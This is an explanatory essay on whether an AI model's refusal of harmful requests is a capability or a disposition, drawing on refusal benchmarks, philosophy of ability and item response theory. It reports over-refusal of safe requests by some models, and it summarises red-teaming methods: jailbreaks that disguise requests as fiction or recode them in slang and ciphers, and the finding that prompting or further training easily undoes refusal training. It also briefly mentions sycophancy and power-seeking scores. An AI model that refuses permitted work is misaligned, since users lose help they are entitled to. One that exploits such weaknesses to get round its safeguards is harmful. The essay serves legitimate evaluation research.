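# Is refusing a harmful request a capability or a disposition, and does it matter for measurement?

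## What refusal is and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions, and the same training teaches them to decline some requests. A user who asks for help building a bomb, for example, will normally get an apology and a statement that the model can't help. A response in which a model declines to do what the user asked is called a refusal, and most research studies refusals of harmful requests. To test for refusal, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and report the refusal rate, which is the share it refuses.

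It is less clear whether the refusal rate describes a capability (something a system would reliably succeed at if it tried), a disposition (what a system tends to do in given circumstances), or a combination of the two.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to produce a toxic gas. It may have recognised the danger. It may refuse anything that sounds alarming, in which case it would also turn away a parent asking which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Or it may not know the procedure, and would have written nonsense if it had tried. The reply can read the same in every case, so a single refusal is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

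A refusal typically scores zero on a capability test, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that declines questions it could have answered scores below its real ability. On a safety test, a refusal counts as a success whatever the reason for it, so a model can score well because it is cautious about everything or does not know the answer.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, a study of refusals in public training data, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) attribute refusal mostly to the next stage, post-training. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good answer, written by people or by another model, and adjust the model's parameters to make the good answer more probable. Some of the pairs show a harmful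 request followed by a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that in a sample of 256 examples from one safety-training dataset, most of the answers that contained a refusal opened with a stock refusal phrase and then gave a reason.

The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same request. A person or another model labels which answer is better, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the preferred kind. If the labels favour a polite refusal over a bomb recipe, polite refusals become more likely. Von Recum and colleagues describe what the model learns as a function that takes the developer's standing instructions and the user's message and returns 1 for "refuse" or 0 for "don't refuse". Nobody writes this function down, so the model has to learn it from examples. The same round of training also teaches the model to be useful, which is one reason why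 refusal and competence are hard to separate afterwards.

They can appear at different times, though. In *XSTest*, a test of unnecessary refusals, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note that an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and should refuse to aid dangerous acts, but they did not define harm precisely. A year later the company had human annotators pick the more helpful and less harmful answer, which left the definition to their judgement. It then wrote a list of principles, called a "constitution", and had an AI system check answers against it. Anthropic still broadly works this way, and says the post-training of its recent Claude models aims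 to match the values in Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or for "safe completion", meaning as much help as the model can safely give. Some policies have more authority than others. Users cannot override the policy against helping to make a bomb, but a user who asks for a "roast" should generally get one, because the policy against abuse has lower authority.

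A change in written policy can show up in test results. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o mostly answered them but still refused every request for sexually explicit writing. This fits the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, which permits discussion of adult topics and rules out erotica. The link to the Spec is the researchers' inference, but it is a good one, because a model that had merely become worse at spotting sexual content would presumably have complied with some of the explicit requests too.

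### Filters around the model

A refusal can come from the model or from a filter around it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which alter the model, from system-level defences, which leave it unchanged and screen its inputs or outputs. Companies often use both.

The difference is easiest to see when a company offers one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users and relaxes some of those safeguards. One product could answer a question about a virus that the other blocks, even though the underlying model has the same capabilities and dispositions in both.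 Companies can also adjust these blocks after release. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on the earlier Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

A tester who isn't looking for the difference may mistake a refusal triggered by a separate classifier for one by the model itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests, reports that when the classifiers around Fable 5 flagged a prompt, the prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Most testers used the API, where the same flag produced an outright refusal.

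### The parts of a refusal test

A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests and, ideally, a matched set of harmless ones. The tester sends each request to the model under fixed settings. A judge then labels each answer, for example as refusal or compliance. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases or another language model. The result is the share of answers with a given label.

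HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. To write them, Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and then looked for behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. Some are bare requests, while others include context so that a search engine could not supply the answer. One, for example, gives the profile of a fictional voter and asks for a personalised email to her alleging election fraud.

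The authors present HarmBench as a framework for "automated red teaming and robust refusal". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points, so the test asks mainly whether refusals survive pressure. An attack method turns each behaviour *y* into test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, prompts designed to get the behaviour out of the model. A classifier *c* reads each answer *f*(*x*ᵢ) and returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The score is the attack success rate:

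ASR = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

A refusal contributes 0 to this sum. So does an answer in which the model tried to help and got nowhere.

SORRY-Bench also consists of harmful requests and is designed to cover topics evenly. Xie and colleagues noticed that ten earlier datasets had far more requests about fraud than about self-harm, so they included ten requests for each of 44 topics, 440 in all. They also reworded every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion tactics, ciphers and other languages, which added 8,800 more. Their judge is a small language model that they trained on human labels. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 81%, compared with 37% for a search for stock refusal phrases.

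SORRY-Bench describes what it evaluates as models' "ability to recognize and reject unsafe user requests", which presents refusal as a skill with two parts. Its labels don't directly record either recognition or rejection. An answer counts as "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe request, and everything else, including gibberish, counts as refusal.

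A model that refused every message it ever received would get a perfect score on both tests. Harmless requests are there to catch it.

XSTest was an early attempt at this. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, in ten types, using vocabulary that resembles that of unsafe questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or where to buy a can of coke. They made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by changing killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) to killing a person. They labelled the answers themselves, as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Their stated goal was "not to test general model capabilities" but to test for exaggerated safety, "the propensity of models to refuse prompts even though they are safe". Propensity is another word for disposition. XSTest and SORRY-Bench both count refusals, but their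 authors use different terms for what they are counting.

The results show why a test needs both safe and unsafe requests. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused under 1% of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. The paper attributes the needless refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. This seems right for many cases, but perhaps not all. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 acknowledged the game but still declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life".

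XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly, and it introduces a much larger, machine-generated set. It measures over-refusal, defined as withholding a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible, on borderline prompts, where a well-calibrated model should be able to tell safe from unsafe. To make these prompts, a model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five milder ones that still sounded risky. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This yielded 80,000 prompts, and the benchmark adds 600 toxic ones to detect models that accept everything.

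Some of the machine-made labels are wrong, because the voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if one candidate in ten is toxic, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are toxic, and refusing those is not an error. The harder subset of about 1,000 prompts contains only safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected, so a 30% refusal rate on it does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary borderline questions.

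A tester who uses both harmless and harmful requests can report two error rates, over-refusal on the harmless set and harmful compliance on the harmful set. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports both for 21 models. On OR-Bench, Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese model of similar size, had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%. A single refusal rate over all requests would have made Airavata look more careful than Qwen. Developers face the same problem when comparing versions of their own models. On tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more.

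Tests that claim to measure refusal often rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Correlations between pairs of refusal benchmarks were often weak, and some were near zero or negative. The researchers do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly built, since refusal may have several dimensions and different tests may measure different ones.

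### Declining for other reasons

Models also decline harmless requests because they lack the information, the question has no answer, or the task needs an ability they don't have. Von Recum and colleagues call these "cannot" refusals, as opposed to "should not" refusals, and their 16 categories cover both. The wording of a refusal does little to distinguish the two, because a model can say "I can't help with that" in either case.

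In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that separate refusing for lack of knowledge from refusing for safety. For example, a question about how to find someone's phone number may concern a fictional person, whose number doesn't exist, or a real private individual, whose number the model should not help find. Each request also has a near-identical partner that the model should answer. The final 213 sets include only those on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so they are clear cases by design.

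Ordinary test results are harder to interpret, especially for weaker models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from four fairly small models. A judge had rated all the answers non-harmful, but only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

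Matched harmless requests can show that a model reacts to alarming words, but they cannot show whether a model that refused to explain how to make the toxic gas knew how. Testing that requires a version of the model that will try to answer. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, a task the released version might have declined.

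## What would make refusal a capability or a disposition

Testing with helpful-only models assumes a difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Philosophers and psychologists have tests for that difference, developed mostly for people, animals and ordinary objects. These tests show fairly consistently that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests often keeps the ability to comply but loses the tendency. Their results for refusal itself are less consistent, partly because "refusing" can mean more than one thing.

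### Success if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. They take the idea from philosophical work on human abilities that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910. In the full version, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which the model's output reliably succeeds at X if the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at X.

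A model is "trying" to do X, in this sense, if assuming that it aims at X predicts its outputs better than the alternatives do. This doesn't require the model to have a will. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test: the output should change when a tester changes something relevant to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "plus" to "the sum of" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the model still gives the right answer, but it would answer 57 to 24 plus 34 as well, so it isn't adding.

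Their human example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If he is really sorting them by wear, and the forgeries in this batch happen to be the worn ones, he will get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries.

Applying this to refusal requires deciding what X is. If X is producing a refusal, nearly every chatbot can do it, since a model need only write that it can't help. Selective refusal, which means declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, is a more interesting candidate. Harding and Sharadin don't work through this case, but existing refusal tests already contain both kinds of change that their test requires. XSTest pairs questions that differ mainly in whether they are harmful, while SORRY-Bench rewords requests without changing how harmful they are. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse both questions in an XSTest pair, and it may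 comply when a dangerous request is written in unfamiliar slang. Like Kevin, it is doing a different task that overlaps with the intended one on easy cases.

The definition requires success in only some background conditions, which need not be the default ones. A helpful-only model might sort requests very well if its instructions told it to decline the harmful ones. It would then have the capability for selective refusal, even though it refuses almost nothing in ordinary use. A default refusal rate is therefore poor evidence for or against this capability.

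Other definitions of capability leave out trying. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is a measurable behaviour whose average score stays significantly above a baseline across a range of queries and prompts, and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items, mainly so that developers don't mistake one failed item for a missing skill. Both definitions may suit their purposes, but they are too broad to explain what refusal is, because any stable habit qualifies. Under either one, refusing everything or apologising in every answer would count as a capability.

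*The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training. If a model normally refuses a dangerous question but answers it correctly when given a trick prompt, the capability to answer was latent.

### Competence, performance and masking

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies a capacity, from performance, the behaviour an observer sees. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines need the same distinction. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate it for language models without relying on the idea of knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the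 computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Performance can overstate a student's competence if they cheat, or understate it if they are anxious. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers are quick to discount a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. One of their examples of a misleading failure is the mirror test, in which experimenters put a visible mark on an animal and see whether it uses its reflection to find the mark. An animal may recognise itself but fail because it has no motivation to remove the mark.

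A model that declines a chemistry question likewise fails it, but the failure is weak evidence about how much chemistry the model knows. Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic interference", in which a network has a mechanism that solves a problem but another process interferes with it. Their example is a small network that had learned a general method for clock arithmetic but still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. They don't apply the term to refusal, but it seems to fit well.

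However, competence is relative to a standard of success, and capability tests and safety tests apply opposite standards to the same reply. A model that can answer a chemistry question may fail a chemistry test because it tends to refuse, and a model that can detect a dangerous request may fail a safety test because it tends to be helpful. So the distinction alone can't settle whether refusal is a competence or an obstacle to one, since that depends on which standard the tester has chosen.

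According to *The Material Mind*, a dispositional property is one whose definition essentially involves what would happen in certain circumstances. It gives the example of a fragile vase, which would break if it fell on a hard floor. Similarly, a model with a disposition to refuse would decline if a user made a harmful request, even if no user ever makes one.

A disposition can also be present but fail to show under the conditions that would normally trigger it. Philosophers call this masking. Bubble wrap masks a vase's fragility, because the wrapped vase survives a fall but is as fragile as before. Harding and Sharadin use masking to explain content filters. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the combined system would be unable to produce harmful content, but the model inside would keep its general ability to do so, masked by the filter. The extra safeguards around Claude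 Fable 5.1 work roughly this way.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, are harder to classify. Perhaps disguising a request as fiction masks a disposition to refuse that is still there. Or perhaps the disposition was always narrower, and the model only tended to refuse harmful requests that looked harmful. Which description fits depends on what circumstances count as normal. People roughly agree that a vase is not normally wrapped. But some users of a public chatbot will predictably disguise their requests, so the narrower description seems more accurate for a publicly released model.

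### Three positions

The best argument for the position that refusal is a skill is that good refusers differ from bad ones mainly in how accurately they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To decide whether to answer a question about mixing cleaning products, a model has to know some chemistry and infer what the user wants. If it reads Hindi badly, it will miss threats in Hindi. Making the model stricter doesn't help, because it will also refuse more harmless requests. SORRY-Bench describes refusal as an ability, which fits this view.

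The argument works well for recognising harm and less well for declining to help. A model could use the same skill to pick out harmful requests and answer them with special care, so something besides the skill has to explain why a model declines when it recognises harm.

The rival view is that refusal is a disposition, because the model could have complied. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that preference training on human judgements leaves most of a model's underlying abilities intact. It changes the model's parameters very little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. On their account, preference training changes how often the model tries to do the harmful thing. They recommend measuring and reporting a model's "propensity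 to try" where people care about what it will actually do.

This argument is convincing about harmful compliance but less so about refusal. It shows only that preference training left the old abilities in place, and the training may also have had to build a new skill, such as telling harmful requests from ones that only look harmful. It doesn't matter much that refusal is easy to remove, because a skill that is hard to build can still be easy to remove.

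On the remaining view, refusal combines an ability to recognise harm with an inclination to decline once the model has recognised it. This view keeps the best points of both rivals. It also accounts for models that are hard to explain on either simpler view, such as a helpful-only model that can label a request as dangerous and then fulfils it, or an over-cautious model that declines without having identified any danger.

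The main worry about the compound view is that it may be true but uninformative, since almost anything an agent does depends on both ability and inclination. The view has content only if the two can vary separately and a tester can measure them separately. Signal detection theory offers one way to do this, with one number for how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability, d') and another for how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses (the criterion, c). But training may produce a single function from requests to refusals, with no internal part that corresponds to either recognition or inclination. In that case the compound would only be a convenient description of the model's behaviour. Conceptual analysis can't rule this out, though experiments on model internals bear on it. Still, the compound view looks like the best starting point, since each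 of the simple views explains only half of what a good refusal involves.

### Refusing what one could not do

The disposition view relies on the premise that the model could have complied. This may seem to follow from a general rule that one can only refuse what one could do, since we wouldn't say that a man who can't fly refuses to fly.

Someone can refuse to do a thing he is unable to do. If a gang asks him to crack a safe and he declines because it is a crime, his refusal is genuine even if he has no idea how to crack one. Whether declining counts as refusal depends on the reason for it. A tester can sometimes find out why a model declined with a version of the test for trying, which keeps the difficulty of the request the same and changes the harm. Suppose a model doesn't know how to make a certain toxic gas and declines to explain it. If it attempts an equally obscure but harmless synthesis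 and gets it wrong, harm is the better explanation of the refusal. If it declines both, ignorance or general caution explains the behaviour at least as well.

The rule does have a point about consequences, because refusing to give instructions that the model would have got wrong prevents little or no harm today. The refusal may still be good evidence of how the model will behave once it can give correct instructions.

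Harding and Sharadin imagine a harder case, in which preference training is so effective that a model would never try to produce hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that if the model tried, it would succeed, and then their definition implies that it still has the ability. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this kind of objection to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin accept that it is a problem, and add that they aren't sure the conditional has a definite truth value, given how thin their notion of trying is.

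They also mention a possible fix, which is to require that some action leading to the result be practically available. For a model that writes text, they suggest measuring availability by the total probability the model gives to outputs that would count as the action. If that is right, whether the model could have complied is a matter of degree. Successful refusal training gradually makes compliance less available, which weakens the premise of the disposition view, so the view would be strongest for models whose refusals are easiest to break.

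### Capabilities and dispositions as curves

The difference between capabilities and dispositions also has a mathematical form. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, relates the chance of success on a question to a property of the person taking the test. In the two-parameter logistic model the formula is:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

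Here θ is the test taker's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between θ and *b*. When θ equals *b*, the chance of success is 0.5. As θ increases, the chance always rises, approaching 1.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that dispositions need a different curve, because an agent can have too much of a disposition as well as too little. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very reckless agent will try for the $500 and an overly cautious one will take the $10, so only agents with a moderate attitude to risk choose well.

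Their model therefore gives each question an ideal band, with a lower bound *b*ₗ and an upper bound *b*ᵤ, and multiplies two logistic curves:

P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the disposition. The left-hand curve penalises too little of it and the right-hand curve penalises too much, so their product peaks in the middle of the band. The final version replaces *a* with *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *r* is half the width of the band, and multiplies the product by *A* = 1/σ(*a*′*r*)² to make the peak equal to 1. Using *a*′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to 0.5 at the edges.

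The capability model is a limiting case of this one. Hold θ and *b*ₗ fixed and let *b*ᵤ grow without limit. The quantity *b*ᵤ − θ also grows without limit, so the right-hand curve approaches 1. Meanwhile *r* goes to infinity, which takes *a*′ back to *a* and *A* to 1. All that remains is

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)),

which is the two-parameter logistic model with difficulty *b*ₗ. In these terms a capability behaves like a disposition that nobody can have too much of.

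To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four dispositions: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion versus extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on unfamiliar subjects. They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers would mostly reflect a bias and not a lack of ability. They then gave 12 language models system prompts that pushed each disposition to one of seven levels. In most cases, the estimated and instructed levels had a correlation of at least 0.9, though one model barely responded to instructions about introversion.

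They also checked whether dispositions help to predict which questions a model will get right. The baseline was a statistical predictor that used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands. On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable, adding the ideal bands for all four dispositions raised the predictor's average AUROC for neutrally prompted models from 0.673 to 0.693 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1). On six existing benchmarks not designed around dispositions, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it hadn't seen, and close to zero when its training data included questions from the same benchmarks.

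These modest gains suggest that ability ratings leave something out. The four dispositions did not include refusing harmful requests. The closest was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer without knowing the answer, because a prudent model declines in that situation.

### Strictness on harmful and harmless requests

The model can still be applied to harmful requests, though this is an inference beyond what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested. Let θ be a language model's strictness, meaning its overall readiness to refuse. Success on a harmful request means refusing, which requires a minimum θ but sets no upper bound. On a harmless request, success means answering, so θ has only an upper bound.

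Suppose that the slope is 1, the harmful request has a lower bound of 0 and the harmless request has an upper bound of 1. A model with strictness 2 refuses the harmful request with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.88 and answers the harmless one with probability σ(1 − 2) = 0.27. With strictness 0 the figures are 0.50 and 0.73. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of handling both requests correctly is the product:

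| Strictness θ | Refuses the harmful request | Answers the harmless request | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On harmful requests alone, a stricter model always scores higher. The curve has the same shape as a capability curve, even though only a disposition varies. A tester who used only harmful requests could see scores rise from 0.50 to 0.98 and conclude that models were becoming more skilled at refusing. The last column, which follows the two-sided formula with *A* = 1, peaks at a strictness of 0.5, halfway between the bounds, and then falls.

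In this example, changing the strictness cannot raise the last column above 0.39. To exceed that, the system must respond more sharply to the difference between the requests. With a slope of 4 and a strictness of 0.5, it would handle each request correctly with probability 0.88, and both with probability 0.78. Here the slope represents something like skill. In the published model, however, the slope is a property of the question, and each AI system has only one number, its disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that a system might need two. For refusal it probably does, because strictness alone can't describe a system that has become better at telling the requests apart.

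### Declining questions the model cannot answer

Researchers who study refusals for lack of information often call refusal a capability outright. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) tests whether models decline when the documents they are given can't support an answer. It starts with questions that leading models could answer from the documents, then introduces defects using 176 recipes. For example, two passages might disagree about a company's revenue, or the name of the chief executive might be missing. A competent model should still answer when the defect is mild, but refuse when it is moderate or severe. To count as correct, a refusal must also give the right reason.

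Muhamed and colleagues evaluated more than 30 models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single-document questions, 73.0%, but its accuracy fell to 36.1% on multi-document questions, where no model reached 50%. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, but it did this by also refusing over 60% of the answerable questions, and it gave the right reason in only 54.1% of cases. They conclude that refusal involves two separate skills, detecting that something is wrong and identifying what it is.

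Refusal accuracy didn't follow answer accuracy. In one family of Qwen models, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the 4-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. In another family, preference training raised refusal accuracy at every size compared with instruction tuning alone, by a factor of up to 3.4. Muhamed and colleagues describe selective refusal as a "trainable, alignment-sensitive capability".

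The evidence only partly supports calling refusal a capability. A disposition would also be trainable and sensitive to alignment methods. Across models, needless refusals and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78, as one would expect if the models differed largely in how cautious they were. The requirement to name the defect is better evidence of a skill, because a model can't satisfy it by refusing more often.

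In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate skill from caution. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A model with a perfect score is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, however often it refuses overall.

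Testers can't observe these probabilities in a single run, so the method uses two passes. In the first, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it has to answer the questions it declined. This sorts the questions into four groups by whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues assume that the two outcomes come from two hidden variables with a joint normal distribution, and find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts. They convert this into a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

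Pan and colleagues then used four system prompts to make five models more or less cautious. Relative to its average, the refusal rate varied more than four times as much as the Refusal Index, with coefficients of variation of 0.39 and 0.09. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, was less stable than the others. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's readiness to refuse can change while how well it chooses which questions to refuse stays roughly the same. Pan and colleagues say that a model can adjust its refusal rate more easily than it can learn to rank questions by difficulty.

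The index measures more than general ability. Across 16 models, accuracy on factual questions accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index, and a model's company or family predicted it better than the model's size did. But the index also depends on the setting. In a smaller comparison of five models, it averaged 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts and 0.24 when the supplied documents contradicted each other.

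Neither result automatically carries over to harmful requests, and Muhamed and colleagues explicitly distinguish their subject from refusals to comply. For the Refusal Index, a second pass can show whether the model would have answered wrongly, but it can't show whether a request is harmful, because that depends on a policy people have written. Ability also plays the opposite role. Pan and colleagues count it as a mistake when a model declines a factual question it could have answered correctly, whereas a model that declines to give bomb-making instructions it could have written correctly has done what its developers wanted.

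## Does refusal rise with general ability across models?

If refusing harmful requests is a skill, models that do well on general tests should usually refuse well too. If developers can set refusal separately from general ability, that pattern could be weak or missing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' general ability with their scores on dozens of safety measures, including several for refusal.

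Ren and colleagues worried mainly that a company could train a larger model, see it score higher on a "safety" test that mostly measures general ability, and present the gain as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing and conclude that about half of the safety tests they examined make it possible, though most of the refusal tests do not.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues ran 26 openly available chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. The results form a matrix *B*, with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

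They then reduced each row to one number using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the formula is:

Capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Each model's score was the sum of its rescaled test results, each multiplied by the weight for that test. Scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 chat model. A single number seems a fair summary, since it captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results.

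The last step is a rank correlation. It involves ranking the models by capability score, ranking them again by a safety score, and comparing the two orders. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

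Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation of the safety test. Higher safety scores always mean safer, so a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer on the test. They describe any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

### Moral knowledge, hazardous knowledge and refusal

Some figures differ between the preprint and conference versions of the work. The conference version lists 22 chat models and uses 14 capability tests. It takes its weights from a matrix of rank correlations, which makes them less sensitive to outliers. The table gives the results most relevant to refusal.

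| Test | A higher score means | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.822 | 0.80 |
| SafetyBench | More correct answers to multiple-choice safety questions | 0.717 | 0.77 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (MITRE part) | More refusals to help with cyberattacks | 0.404 | 0.55 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | Fewer harmful answers | −0.182 | −0.37 to 0.24, by topic |
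| HarmBench, three kinds of attack | Fewer harmful answers under attack | −0.314, −0.428, −0.284 | −0.188 to −0.415, by attack and type of capability |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −0.499 | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.811 to −0.875 | −0.86 to −0.87 |

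Moral knowledge and hazardous knowledge both rise with general ability about as closely as one capability test rises with another. The correlation for hazardous knowledge is negative only because Ren and colleagues inverted the score, so that a model gets a higher safety score for answering more questions wrongly.

Refusal was much more weakly related to general ability. More capable chat models did slightly worse on plain harmful requests and somewhat worse still under all three kinds of attack. In this group, the more capable models knew far more about ethics and weapons but were no better at resisting attacks on their refusals. This is roughly what one would expect if recognising harm grows with ability and the inclination to decline does not.

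Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar division, in which tests of moral knowledge track capability but tests of moral tendencies don't. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify moral considerations, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what Ren and colleagues call propensities. They strongly warn that such distinctions, especially without empirical testing, "should never be relied upon or taken seriously".

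Their own figures give two reasons to heed the warning. In the preprint, MACHIAVELLI's correlation with capability is −0.499, so more capable models behave worse. In the conference version it is 0.48, and Ren and colleagues write that power-seeking and ethical violations decrease as capability improves. Both versions describe higher scores as safer. Their lists of chat models differ by only four models, which seems too few to explain the reversal. It is more likely that they flipped the score inconsistently, but neither version discusses the change. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, MACHIAVELLI is not usable evidence for either side.

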